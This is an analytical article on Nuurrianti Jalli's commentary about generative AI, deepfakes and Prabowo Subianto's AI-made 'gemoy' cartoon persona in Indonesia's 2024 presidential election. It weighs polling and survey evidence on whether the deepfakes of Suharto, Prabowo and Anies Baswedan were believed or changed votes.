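# Nuurrianti Jalli on generative AI and deepfakes in Indonesia's 2024 election

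## Who is Nuurrianti Jalli, and what did Jalli write about the 2024 election?

Nuurrianti Jalli is a media and technology scholar who studies misinformation, political communication and AI governance in Malaysia, Indonesia and the rest of Southeast Asia. Fulcrum's *Nuurrianti Jalli*, a contributor page on the commentary site of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, now lists Jalli as an associate professor at Sunway University in Malaysia and a research affiliate at Monash University Indonesia. In 2024 Jalli was an assistant professor at Oklahoma State University in the United States and a visiting fellow at ISEAS, and most of Jalli's work on Indonesia's election dates from those posts. Jalli came to the subject from studying organised propaganda. In *Misguided Democracy in Malaysia and Indonesia*, Jalli and Idris (2023) examined how propagandists, state bodies and political factions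 use social media to mislead the public. At the book's launch, Jalli told a reporter that the aim was to make readers aware that people with agendas shape much of the information they get (Free Malaysia Today, *Authors’ new book exposes role of disinformation in political dialogue*, 2024).

Generative AI was a new tool for that trade in Indonesia's presidential election of 14 February 2024. Developers train this software on very large collections of existing material, and it produces new text, images, sound or video when a user types a request or supplies a photo or recording to start from. Tools like this produced the cuddly cartoon portraits of the winning candidate, Prabowo Subianto, which were obviously drawings.

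A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person seem to say or do something they did not. On a podcast from The Conversation (2024), Lilik Mardjianto, a journalism lecturer at Universitas Multimedia Nusantara, described a method common in Indonesia, in which the maker takes a real video of a politician and alters the voice with AI so that the politician appears to speak another language. The outgoing president, Joko Widodo, was made to appear to speak Mandarin. A voice clone is AI-generated speech that sounds like a particular person. The maker feeds recordings of that person into software, which can then read any script in their voice.

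Both techniques can be used without deceiving anyone. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, addressed an online rally from prison in December 2023 through an AI-generated image and a voice clone. Context defines a deepfake more narrowly than the definition above, as only AI-made video or audio "broadcast as authentic". The difference matters in Indonesia because the makers of some of the best-known fakes there may not have meant to fool anybody. Synthetic campaigning is the broader term for any use of AI-made images, voices, video or chatbots in an election campaign, deceptive or not.

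### The texts and talks

Jalli returned to the Indonesian race, or to the problems it raised, on at least seven occasions:

- Early January 2024: an interview with the reporter Rina Chandran for Context. A Malaysian newspaper carried it on 3 January, as The Star's *Deepfakes deceive voters from India to Indonesia before elections* (2024), and Dawn in Pakistan ran it a day later.
- February 2024, before the vote: an episode of The Conversation Weekly, a podcast from The Conversation, with Mardjianto and the editor Nurul Fitri Ramadhani as the other guests.
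- 16 February 2024: RSIS's *AI and Elections* (2024), a policy commentary with Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore.
- 2024, after the vote: Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay with Maria Monica Wihardja of ISEAS, number 188 in the site's series for that year.
- 14 August 2024: a talk on AI and political disinformation in Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia. The organiser's account is ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's *Hybrid Seminar on “Disinformation and Misinformation in Election Campaigns in Southeast Asia”* (2024).
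- 2025: Fulcrum's *How TikTok’s Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia’s 2024 Election*, a long study with Ika Ningtyas and Yearry Panji Setianto, also number 52 in the ISEAS Perspective series for 2025.
- 2026: Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on Social Media Platforms in Southeast Asia*, an essay with Wihardja on AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision.

Only the interview and the podcast came out before voting began. The commentary with Trajano appeared two days after polling day, though its synopsis describes the election as upcoming.

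### The election

Indonesians elect a president and a vice-president as a pair, and three pairs stood in 2024. Widodo could not run again because he had served two terms, the constitutional limit. The General Elections Commission (KPU), which runs elections and sets campaign rules, announced the official result on 20 March 2024.

| Candidate for president | Running mate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
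| Prabowo Subianto, defence minister and former general | Gibran Rakabuming Raka, mayor of Surakarta | 96,214,691 | 58.59% |
| Anies Baswedan, former governor of Jakarta | Muhaimin Iskandar, deputy speaker of the House | 40,971,906 | 24.95% |
| Ganjar Pranowo, former governor of Central Java | Mahfud MD, a minister under Widodo | 27,040,878 | 16.47% |

Prabowo's margin makes it hard to credit AI with the outcome. He finished 55 million votes ahead of Anies. About 14 million of his voters would have had to switch to one of the other two candidates just to force a second round.

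Prabowo also had a large and quite ordinary advantage in President Widodo's support. Widodo had beaten him in 2014 and 2019, then made him defence minister. In 2024 Widodo backed Prabowo, although Widodo's own party, PDI-P, had nominated Ganjar. Widodo's eldest son, Gibran, linked the two men as Prabowo's running mate. Gibran was 36, and candidates for president or vice president normally had to be at least 40. In October 2023 a court made an exception for younger people who had held elected regional office. Lim (2024), in *Controversial ex-general Prabowo Subianto is likely Indonesia's next president*, pointed out that the ruling came from Widodo's brother-in-law. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto, in the Fulcrum study, call Widodo's endorsement "a critical enabling factor" in Prabowo's campaign and add that Gibran's place on the ticket helped it with younger voters.

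Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto write that more than half of the 205 million people eligible to vote were under 40. These voters were 14 or younger when the dictator Suharto resigned in 1998, and the youngest were born after Indonesia became a democracy.

Suharto, a general, led a brutal military dictatorship in Indonesia for 32 years. He gave up power amid the unrest that followed the Asian financial crisis, and died in 2008. His party, Golkar, outlived the regime and in 2024 belonged to the coalition behind Prabowo, who had been a special forces commander under Suharto and, for a time, his son-in-law. Lim also describes allegations that tie Prabowo to atrocities in East Timor and to the kidnapping of 20 democracy activists in 1998. Prabowo denies wrongdoing in both cases, but the United States refused him entry until 2020 because of this record. Many voters knew only second-hand the history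 behind the video of the dead Suharto urging people to vote for Golkar and the cartoon that made Prabowo look cute.

### What Jalli said before the vote

About six weeks before polling day, Jalli told Context that deepfakes of all three presidential candidates and their running mates were already circulating and could influence the outcome. Jalli said AI tools "can significantly influence voter perceptions and behaviour", citing microtargeting and sheer volume.

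Microtargeting means sending voters different political messages based on their personal data. Campaigns were doing this long before generative AI; Trajano and Jalli, in the RSIS commentary, cite Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as an example. But people had to write and produce each version of a message, which limited the number of versions. Generative AI removes much of that work. In principle, a campaign with good enough data could now tell a devout voter in West Java one false story about a rival and a student in Makassar another, and neither would see the other's message. Jalli was referring specifically to microtargeting with disinformation, which is false content spread deliberately to mislead.

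Nothing in the interview shows an Indonesian campaign using personalised messaging. The Indonesian examples in Chandran's article are AI-made TikTok videos of Prabowo and Anies speaking fluent Arabic. They were public, so anyone could watch and share them, and they weren't labelled as AI-made. The article's closest example of personalised messaging comes from India, where Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose company is The Indian Deepfaker, was preparing to make individual video messages from politicians. Jadoun meant them for party workers rather than voters, and planned to watermark them as AI-made.

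The point about volume is easier to accept. Jalli said that AI could spread false narratives at "a scale and speed unachievable by human actors alone", and Jadoun told the same reporter that making a deepfake now took almost no time or effort. The article also cites an estimate from DeepMedia, a company that develops detection tools, that there were at least 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide in 2023. But that estimate covers deepfakes on every subject, so it doesn't show how many Indonesians came across a political one. A larger supply of deepfakes also doesn't give people more time to watch them.

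Jalli also claimed in the interview that AI-generated content does additional damage where misinformation is already common. This is plausible for Indonesia, but one could also argue the reverse. People who have lived with political hoaxes for years may have learned to distrust what they see, or may have already made up their minds, so one more fake would change little. Deciding between these possibilities requires data on voters, and Jalli offered none at that stage.

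Online falsehoods, which Indonesians call "hoaks", spread widely during the 2019 presidential campaign, when Widodo defeated Prabowo for the second time. On the podcast a few weeks later, Jalli told The Conversation that online rumours had contributed to the violence after that election, in which ten people died during protests against Widodo's re-election. This is the most serious harm Jalli described before the 2024 vote, and it explains why a scholar of Indonesian disinformation would be alarmed by better tools for making it. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because the unrest came before the present generation of AI tools. Prabowo's public challenge to the result also played a part. It is hard to say how much of the violence was due to online falsehoods and how much to his refusal to concede, and Jalli did not try to do so in that remark.

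Jalli also reported that fact-checkers felt they were playing catch-up with AI-generated hoaxes. "Everything goes viral first", Jalli said, and journalists then try to debunk it "after millions of people watched it". Some of these fakes were easy to expose (Suharto had been dead for nearly 16 years), but a correction that takes an afternoon to write can still arrive after most of the audience has moved on. The fact-checkers' account deserves some weight because they do this work, but it doesn't show how many viewers believed the hoaxes. Millions of people may watch a dead president endorse a party because they know it is a fake and find it funny or creepy.

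Jalli also described how a crude fake might help the candidate it shows. Indonesia has the largest Muslim population of any country, and Jalli suggested that voters see fluent Arabic as a good sign in a Muslim leader, so a clip of a candidate speaking it could raise the candidate's profile and "perhaps create more positive perception". Jalli presented this as a possibility and gave no figure for how many people thought better of Prabowo or Anies after seeing the clips.

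In their commentary, published just after the vote, Trajano and Jalli wrote of the 2016 American election that disinformation and propaganda had "demonstrably shifted voter attitudes and turnout" and influenced final margins, but they did not say how large the shift was. They claimed much less about the Indonesian race, calling it "an opportunity to observe and analyse" the use of AI in propaganda, which was a fair description given what was known that week. They also warned against blaming poorer or less educated voters for falling for fakes, because the heads of large companies have fallen for cloned voices too.

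Everything Jalli said before polling day was therefore a forecast. Jalli wrote about what fakes "can" do, and testing that would have meant finding out who saw a given fake, who believed it, and whether any of them voted differently as a result. Many people made similar predictions at the time, and later reviews have disputed the strongest of them. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed elections worldwide and concluded that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 did not happen. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler (2024) found that campaigns in Indonesia, India and Pakistan used AI more heavily than those in Europe, but mostly not to deceive voters.

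Jalli became more cautious once there was something to measure. In the Fulcrum essay, which draws on a national survey of Indonesian voters, Jalli and Wihardja wrote that the effect of two viral deepfakes on votes "remains uncertain". According to the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, Jalli described AI-related misinformation in Southeast Asia at the August seminar as an emerging issue that was not yet dominant, and expected misuse to grow as the tools became easier to get.

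## What did Jalli say the cuddly cartoon of Prabowo achieved?

In the 2024 Fulcrum essay, Jalli and Wihardja wrote that the effects of cartoon images on voters "are more difficult to judge" than those of deepfakes. But a year later, in the Fulcrum study of TikTok, Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto wrote that Prabowo had "successfully rebranded himself". Polls support a modest version of the later claim, since many Indonesians knew the new persona and liked it. They are much weaker evidence that the persona won Prabowo the election, and almost no evidence that the AI cartoon did.

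### The cartoon and the rest of the persona

Gemoy is Indonesian slang for cute or cuddly, and it became the name for Prabowo's image in the 2024 campaign. He was 72 and had run his two earlier campaigns as a fiery nationalist. Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) describes a doe-eyed, chubby-cheeked cartoon of him making Korean-style finger hearts and cradling his cat, Bobby. The cartoon appeared on billboards across the country, on stickers and sweatshirts, and all over TikTok.

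The artist Adriansyah and his wife, Lusi Yulistia, used Midjourney to make commissioned pictures of Prabowo and Gibran. Midjourney is an American image generator whose guidelines forbid its use in political campaigns. Lusi told Reuters that she used it only to change an original photo "into a certain theme".

Much of the persona had nothing to do with AI. Prabowo really did dance, with awkward moves that Arab News' *Dance moves and deepfakes* (2024) likens to local martial arts. His cat, Bobby, is also real. Global Voices' *Indonesian presidential winner charms youth vote with dances, TikTok, and cats* (2024) describes an Instagram post in which Prabowo poses with Bobby and the Chinese ambassador. Sastramidjaja and Alauddin write in *Strategies of seduction on social media* that Prabowo began posing with his cat in response to Anies, whose team was already posting about cats, and that influencers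 turned Prabowo's dance into a TikTok challenge, in which users film themselves copying the moves. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto also mention celebrity endorsements and a campaign version of a hit song, which had 21 million TikTok views by November 2024.

This mixture makes the biggest numbers hard to use. Reuters reported some 19 billion views for TikTok posts tagged #Prabowo, but that tag covers dances, speeches and attacks on him as well as cartoons. The nickname gemoy also predates the campaign's AI platform, which opened on 20 December 2023. In Antara's *TKN survei LSI Denny JA tunjukkan Prabowo makin digemari milenial*, the campaign team was already citing a poll from 6–13 November in which millennials liked the name because it suited how relaxed Prabowo stayed when insulted.

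### How TikTok was meant to soften his image

Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto explain the rebranding through the way TikTok chooses what to show people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. TikTok promotes videos according to engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and duets (videos that users film alongside someone else's). A clip from an account with few followers can therefore reach millions.
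2. Light and emotional clips attract more engagement than detailed discussion of policy, so they spread further and campaigns have a reason to make more of them.
3. Supporters join in. TikTok's templates and music, together with the campaign's own AI tools, let them produce material that looks spontaneous and brings in still more engagement.
4. TikTok also fits each feed to what the user has watched before. People who enjoy Prabowo clips get more of them, and questions about his policies or his human rights record drop out of view.

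The best evidence on these steps comes from *踊れば勝てる？* ("Can you win by dancing?"), a Japanese study by Okamoto, Yagi and Kuno (2025) of 7,361 election videos from the year before the vote. During the campaign, 59 videos a day named Anies or his running mate, and 52 named Prabowo or Gibran. But the Prabowo and Gibran videos drew 189 million views a day, against 104 million for the other pair. That fits a system that rewards engagement over volume, though the same pattern could be expected if Prabowo was simply more popular.

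Okamoto and colleagues then watched 297 videos with at least 10 million views each. None covered the facts most awkward for the ticket, such as Prabowo's alleged abuses as an army officer. This strongly supports the claim that his record dropped out of view, at least in the most popular clips.

The same TikTok videos give less support to the idea that cuteness crowded out everything else. From candidate registration to polling day, 168 of the popular videos backed Prabowo and Gibran, and only 16 showed Prabowo or supporters dancing. Others showed patriotic speeches, answers from the debates, Gibran as a spokesman for the young, and explanations of the promise of free lunches. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto write that complex questions about Prabowo's policies were missing from the dominant discussion. They may still be right, because a video can explain the free lunches without discussing who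 will pay for them.

The argument of Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto also contains a tension, because they report that clips of Prabowo answering questions about human rights circulated widely on TikTok after a debate in December 2023. In that debate he acknowledged ordering the release of abducted activists and said he was unsure what happened to them afterwards. The subject therefore remained in public view, though the critics' account of it seems to have disappeared.

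Prabowo also dodged scrutiny in ways that did not depend on TikTok. Tapsell reports in *The great rebrand* that he avoided interviews with Indonesian journalists who might ask difficult questions, and that he was the only candidate who did not answer a Human Rights Watch questionnaire.

### The photo app and its data

The AI platform came from PRIDE, a volunteer group whose name is short for Prabowo-Gibran Digital Team. At the launch, the campaign chairman, Rosan Roeslani, said it would help win back "the voices and hearts" of Generation Z, as VOI's *Prabowo-Gibran Digital Volunteer Launches First Political AI In Indonesia* reported. Its best-known tool was fotober2.ai, a selfie app that put supporters into AI-made pictures with the candidates. Reuters mentions one scene of a jungle trek beside Prabowo in a safari suit.

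Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto report that people used the app more than 2.5 million times within six weeks, but one person could have used it dozens of times. Even if each use came from a different voter, the total would equal only 2.6% of Prabowo's votes, and people who want a picture with a candidate mostly like him already. The pictures may have had more effect on the friends who saw them online, but nobody has published how many friends saw them or what they thought.

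In 2024 Jalli and Wihardja also pointed out that the app required users to hand over personal information, and they warned that the campaign might misuse it for microtargeting. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto repeated the warning in 2025, adding that the information included contact details. The worry is reasonable, since any campaign would want a list of sympathisers and their phone numbers, but neither text identifies a targeted message that the campaign sent using this data. Such a list would also be more useful for getting supporters to vote than for converting opponents, few of whom would have signed up for a selfie with Prabowo.

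### From "difficult to judge" to "successfully rebranded"

The two Fulcrum texts conflict less than these phrases suggest. Jalli and Wihardja had already written in 2024 that the cartoons "transformed" an intimidating ex-general into "a cute and cuddly Gen-Z icon", but they found it hard to judge how such images affect voters' psychology. Moreover, the 2025 study is about Prabowo's whole TikTok campaign, in which the cartoon was one of many elements.

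Even so, Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto make the stronger claim that flooding supporters' feeds with flattering clips "boosted Prabowo's popularity". They also write that voters were relying more on surface impressions. Most of their evidence for success is counts of views, followers and app uses, which measure how widely the material spread, not whether it won over people who had disliked Prabowo.

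Fika Juliana Putri, a 19-year-old shopkeeper in East Jakarta who was about to vote for the first time, is the closest example in the news coverage of a voter won over by the persona. "I'll vote for him because he's gemoy," she told Reuters, calling it the main reason. The persona probably did win some votes, but it is hard to tell whether there were thousands of voters like Putri or many millions.

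### What the polls show

Tapsell cites surveys from a month before the election in which 60% of Indonesians had heard of the gemoy campaign, and over 70% of those people liked it or liked it very much. That is a little over 42% of the public, an impressive result for a rebranding and good evidence that the persona reached people and pleased them. It doesn't show whether they liked the cartoon before they supported Prabowo, since someone who had already settled on him would probably enjoy his cartoon too.

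Tapsell also reports that 61.6% of daily TikTok users intended to vote for Prabowo, compared with 40% of daily users of X (formerly Twitter). But TikTok's users are younger, and Prabowo was popular with young people generally, so the gap can't be attributed to what they watched. Limited trust in TikTok also weakens the case that it swayed voters. ISEAS's *Disinformation and Election Propaganda* (2025) found that people aged 15 to 24 named TikTok their most important source of election news, but it ranked only tenth of fifteen sources for trust, even among young people.

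Lay (2025) directly tested the link between liking the persona and preferring the candidate. For *Demam Gemoy Pilpres 2024*, an undergraduate thesis at Gadjah Mada University, Lay surveyed 433 first-time voters from Generation Z. Most of them rated the gemoy image positively, but their ratings accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in voting preference. Lay calls this influence insignificant. It is tiny, but with 433 respondents a correlation of that size would normally be statistically significant. The sample was not random and the analysis was simple, so the thesis can't settle the matter, but its result counts against the view that first-time voters chose Prabowo because he was cute.

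Timing is another test. The official campaign began on 28 November 2023. The table shows support for Prabowo and Gibran in four face-to-face polls from Indikator Politik Indonesia's *Efek Elektoral Debat Capres* (2024), which defines Generation Z as voters aged 26 or younger.

| Poll dates | All voters | Generation Z | Satisfied with Widodo | Dissatisfied with Widodo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Oct – 1 Nov 2023 | 39.7% | 52.4% | 40.9% | 36.3% |
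| 23 Nov – 1 Dec 2023 | 45.8% | 56.6% | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| 30 Dec 2023 – 6 Jan 2024 | 45.8% | 60.5% | 49.4% | 34.0% |
| 10–16 Jan 2024 | 48.6% | 71.6% | 54.9% | 22.9% |

Prabowo gained six points before the official campaign had properly started, then gained nothing overall in December, when his volunteers launched the AI platform. The persona could still have had an effect, because the nickname was already circulating in November and Prabowo's share on polling day was ten points higher than in the last of these polls. But he was well ahead before most of the material that Jalli and co-authors describe had time to influence voters.

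The Generation Z column is the best polling evidence that the persona worked. Support for Prabowo in this group, which the cartoons were aimed at, rose by 15 points between late November and mid-January. Some of that rise is probably noise, since the January poll included only about 260 people of that age, giving a margin of error of around six points. In a later exit poll by the newspaper *Kompas*, cited by Okamoto and colleagues, Prabowo had 65.9% of voters under 26, which is lower than the January figure but still far above his share among older people.

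An earlier jump in Prabowo's support among the young has a more obvious cause, his choice of the young Gibran as his running mate. *The Prabowo-Gibran Pairing* (Muhtadi and Muslim, 2023) shows his support in Generation Z rising from 38.1% to 52.4% around 25 October, when the two registered as candidates. The 38.1% may have been unusually low, because Indikator had him at 47.3% earlier that month. The jump came a month before the campaign began.

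Lau and Wihardja (2024), in *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Election*, used the two-wave ISEAS–LSI survey, which gives a better picture of who changed their minds because it interviewed the same 1,919 voters in November 2023 and in the last days of the campaign. Prabowo's supporters rose from 875 to 1,048, or from just under 50% to 56% of those with a preference. The campaign as a whole may therefore have decided whether Indonesia needed a second round, though Prabowo was the clear leader from the start.

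Lau and Wihardja found that, of the 602 people who changed their answer between interviews, 32% came to rate Prabowo and Gibran's personalities more highly, while 40% came to rate their policies more highly. If the campaign had worked mainly by making Prabowo lovable, the personality figure should have been higher than the policy figure. Among these switchers, Generation Z voters were also more likely than older ones to choose Anies, after accounting for differences such as income and education.

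### Widodo's endorsement and other explanations

Widodo's backing was valuable because almost 80% of the public were satisfied with his performance as president. By early February, 87% of Indonesians believed Widodo supported Prabowo's ticket most, according to Annur (2024) in *Survey Indicator*. Muhtadi and Muslim write that Prabowo's strategy relied mainly on this endorsement from the beginning. Tapsell calls Widodo's support the most important factor for any candidate going into the election, and Okamoto and colleagues attribute Prabowo's win mainly to his standing as Widodo's successor.

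The last two columns of the table support the same conclusion. Everyone in Indonesia could see the billboards and the dancing, whatever they thought of President Widodo. If cuteness had driven Prabowo's rise, his support should also have risen somewhat among Widodo's critics. Instead it rose 14 points among people satisfied with Widodo and fell 13 among the dissatisfied. Perhaps Widodo's critics were never going to be charmed by his chosen successor, but that would still mean that attitudes to Widodo came first.

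Sastramidjaja and Alauddin, however, attribute the victory to the "TikTok effect" as much as to the "Jokowi effect" (Jokowi is Widodo's nickname), and Global Voices also argues that Widodo alone can't explain it. They have a point, because the two causes worked together. Many of Widodo's admirers had voted against Prabowo twice. The endorsement gave them a reason to switch, and the softer persona may have made them more comfortable doing so.

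Widodo's endorsement also helped build the persona. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto note that Prabowo hired the team behind Widodo's victories in 2014 and 2019, and Tapsell writes that Widodo's backing gave Prabowo access to an existing network of friendly influencers. Tapsell also gives an estimate that Prabowo spent up to 30 times as much as his rivals. State resources may have helped too. Okamoto and colleagues report that Widodo handed out food and cash during the campaign, often in areas where Prabowo was thought to be weak. These advantages would have helped Prabowo a lot even without the cartoon.

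### Would a hand-drawn cartoon have done the same?

Prabowo's campaign probably could have made the billboards and stickers without generative AI. A competent illustrator could draw a chubby general with a cat in an afternoon, and Prabowo could afford to hire many. Indonesian campaigns used such material before image generators existed. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto cite research showing that Widodo's team spread political stickers and memes on WhatsApp in 2019.

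AI made more of a difference to speed and quantity. The photo app was used 2.5 million times, or about 60,000 times a day, more than any studio could draw by hand. Supporters could also respond to events quickly. When Gibran mockingly pretended to search for a rival's answer in a January debate, people on Twitter called it cringeworthy. Sastramidjaja and Alauddin describe how admirers on TikTok shared an AI-made picture of the same pose in the gemoy style, which Gibran later used as his profile picture. Neither Jalli's co-authored texts nor the polls compare voters' reactions to AI-made and hand-drawn versions, so any claim that AI itself made the cartoon more persuasive is a guess.

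### Can an obvious cartoon deceive anyone?

The cartoon is openly a drawing and makes no factual claim for a fact-checker to mark as false. Tapsell accepts that the intent of such images "is not to explicitly lie to you", but argues that they whitewash past crimes. Tapsell calls them "softfakes", a term borrowed from Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI. Jalli and Wihardja similarly write of "psychological manipulation" that may be intended to deceive, or as satire or political communication.

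Whether this amounts to deception depends on what the viewer already knows. A voter who has read about the abducted activists and still enjoys the cartoon has not been fooled, but one who has never heard of them and knows Prabowo only as a cuddly grandfather may get a badly wrong idea of him, even though every picture was openly artificial. Endah Triastuti, a communications researcher at the University of Indonesia, told Arab News that many young voters may not know about the allegations. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto write only that this age group "is often seen as" lacking awareness of Prabowo's military record. A survey asking young Prabowo voters what they knew about 1998 would be far better evidence than either remark.

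The filmed dances are genuine, but they raise the same problem. If a cartoon of a sweet old man misleads people about a former special forces commander, real footage of him dancing can mislead them just as well. A "made with AI" label would not help in either case, because it would be false for the footage, and viewers of the cartoon would already know that AI made it.

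## Who believed the deepfakes of Suharto, Prabowo and Anies, and did they change votes?

In the last days of the 2024 campaign, interviewers asked a national sample of Indonesians whether they believed deepfakes of Suharto, Prabowo and Anies. Between 14.5% and 28.2% believed each one. Most people had not come across the deepfakes of the two candidates, Prabowo and Anies, before the interview. The evidence that any of the three deepfakes changed votes is weak.

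### Suharto asks for votes

On 7 January 2024 Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of Golkar, posted a deepfake video of almost three minutes in which Suharto, the dead president, asks Indonesians to vote for the party. Sources disagree about the date. Baharudin (2024), in *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation*, and Subadi (2024), in *Etika Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Iklan Politik*, a study of the ethics of AI in political advertising, both give 7 January. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* gives 6 January in one place and "Sunday", which was the 7th, in another. Priyono (2024), in *Countenancing Disinformation*, gives 8 January, when Aksa put the video on YouTube.

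According to Subadi's transcript, the fake Suharto credits two later presidents, Widodo and Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, with continuing his work, and dreams of modern schools for AI and cybersecurity. He asks people to vote for Golkar's legislative candidates, who included Aksa. Indonesians elected the legislature on the same day as the president. The script doesn't mention Prabowo, so any help it gave him was indirect, through Golkar's place in his coalition and his past as Suharto's son-in-law.

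Baharudin reported that the video had 4.2 million views on X within five days. Chen's *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* later put the count at more than 4.7 million. Aksa said the purpose was "to remind us how important our votes are", and wrote that he was proud of Suharto for developing Indonesia. Critics on X called it immoral to put words in a dead man's mouth. One complained that politicians were reviving dictators "to fool and scare us into votes".

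The reaction was more mixed than those quotations suggest. Subadi sampled 305 comments from Aksa's accounts, classed 134 as negative, 131 as neutral and 40 as positive, and concluded that social media users disapproved. But almost half of the negative comments came from X. On the other platforms only about a third of comments were negative, and some people prayed for Suharto or recalled that Indonesia exported rice in his day. Subadi's sorting is also loose, because the same comment appears as an example of both a neutral and a positive one. It thanks Suharto and predicts that Prabowo will carry on his ideals.

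In the Fulcrum essay, Jalli and Wihardja judge that the video was "likely intended as a messaging tool rather than to deceive". Aksa's caption supports this view, because in it Aksa told viewers that AI had made the video. Aksa also had good reason to be open about it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and others who use these tools often make their use of AI obvious to limit the legal and reputational risks.

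Even so, 14.5% of the people surveyed believed the speech was authentic. Some may have taken it for old footage rather than thinking Suharto was still alive, though the script gives the date of the 2024 vote. A caption is also lost when someone downloads a clip and sends it to a family chat group.

The video could also influence people who knew it was fake. Anton Pratama, a 55-year-old retired officer who grew up under Suharto, told Chen the worry was that Suharto's ideology was becoming popular again, not that anyone would think he was alive. Asking people whether the speech really happened can't detect that kind of influence.

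### Prabowo in Arabic, and a scolding for Anies

Someone made the Arabic video by using AI to turn part of a real speech into Arabic. Prabowo had given the speech in Indonesian at the defence ministry in November 2023 (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024, *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*). The communications ministry listed the clip as a hoax on 9 November, almost three weeks before the official campaign opened.

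Jalli and Wihardja write that the Prabowo video was meant "to boost his credibility with Muslim voters", which matches what Jalli had told The Conversation about the appeal of fluent Arabic. This plausibly explains how the clip might help Prabowo. Why someone made it is less certain, because neither text identifies the maker, who could have been a campaigner or just a fan playing with dubbing software.

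The fake about Anies was an audio recording that spread in January 2024 as the soundtrack of a video. In it, Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party and one of Anies's main backers, appears to scold him. Muhtadi and Wihardja think it was meant to make Anies look like Paloh's puppet, and Jalli and Wihardja write that the makers wanted to deceive voters and undermine him. The intent is easier to infer here, even without knowing who the makers were, because the recording passes for a leaked private conversation and would harm Anies only if listeners thought it was real. Later that month, Anies told a rally that people had to be critical because AI could now generate realistic sound and pictures.

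### What the survey found

The figures on belief come from the ISEAS–LSI survey, which interviewed voters face to face in two waves, on 17–27 November 2023 and 2–9 February 2024. Each wave included 2,020 voters, and 1,919 people took part in both. The sample covered 34 provinces and matched the population on gender, age, religion, ethnicity and urban-rural split.

In the February wave, interviewers played the Arabic video and the Paloh recording to everyone, then asked whether they had come across each clip before and whether the speech or conversation "really took place".

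| Fake | Had seen or heard it before | Believed it | Answered "doubtful" | Didn't know or didn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |

For the Suharto video, Jalli and Wihardja give only the 14.5% who believed it.

More respondents believed the Arabic speech (28.2%) than had already seen it (18.6%). Even if everyone who had already seen the video believed it, another 9.6% of respondents, or about 194 people, believed it after first learning of it from the interviewer. The number is higher if some of those who had already seen it doubted it, which is very likely.

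The 28.2% therefore measures how convincing the clip was when people played it. It is higher than the share of people the clip had fooled during the campaign, which can't be more than 18.6%. If people who had already seen the video believed it at the same rate as everyone else, that share was about 5%. The same assumption gives about 4% for the Paloh recording.

Wihardja co-wrote two accounts of these results, and they differ in tone. Muhtadi and Wihardja present the figures under the heading "Low Exposure, Low Impact", while Jalli and Wihardja stress that "a not insignificant portion" of people believed the fakes. Both descriptions fit the figures, because few people had encountered the fakes, but a fair share of those who did, whether in the interview or elsewhere, believed them.

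### Did people believe what suited them?

Burhanuddin Muhtadi, a scholar of Indonesian politics, and Wihardja used the survey to look for selective exposure and selective belief. Selective exposure is the tendency to come across or seek out content that suits one's political side. Selective belief is the tendency to accept or reject a claim depending on whether it helps or hurts one's preferred candidate. Neyazi and Muhtadi (2021), in *Selective Belief*, had already studied belief in misinformation among 1,820 Indonesians around the 2019 elections. But they had only one survey, which makes it hard to tell whether people believed a rumour because they supported a candidate or supported the candidate because they believed the rumour.

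In the first of two survey waves, in November, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each pair of candidates. Muhtadi and Wihardja then estimated how each extra point changed the odds that a person had seen a fake, or believed it, by February, adjusting for gender, age, income, education and religion.

Muhtadi and Wihardja report odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 28.2% rate of belief means odds of about 0.39. A ratio of 1 means that support for a candidate made no difference to belief in the fake, and a ratio below 1 means that the candidate's supporters were less likely to believe it. If the ratio for Anies were 0.95, for example, each extra point of support would multiply the odds of belief by 0.95, and someone who rated him at 10 would have odds about 40% lower than someone who rated him at 0.

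With three pairs of candidates, two fakes, and separate tests for seeing and believing, there were twelve comparisons. Two reached the usual 95% level of significance:

- The more people leaned towards Anies, the less likely they were to believe the Paloh recording.
- The more people leaned towards Ganjar, the less likely they were to have seen the Arabic video.

The other results on exposure were not significant. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar also seemed less likely to believe the Arabic video, but only at the 85% confidence level, which most researchers would not count as significant. Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely to believe it. Chance alone should produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons, so two in twelve is suggestive but not strong evidence.

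The finding about Anies's supporters is the best evidence of selective belief in a deepfake, but bias is not the only possible explanation. Anies had warned a rally about AI fakes, and his party backers had publicly responded to the recording. His supporters were probably the most likely to hear the warning and the response, so they may have been better informed.

Muhtadi and Wihardja also ran the analysis with the February ratings instead of the November ones, and the pattern became stronger. Prabowo's supporters were more likely to have seen both fakes and to believe the Arabic one, and these results were all significant at the 95% level. They treat this as a check that strengthens their case, but it loses the advantage of having two survey waves, since by February people might have liked Prabowo partly because of the video.

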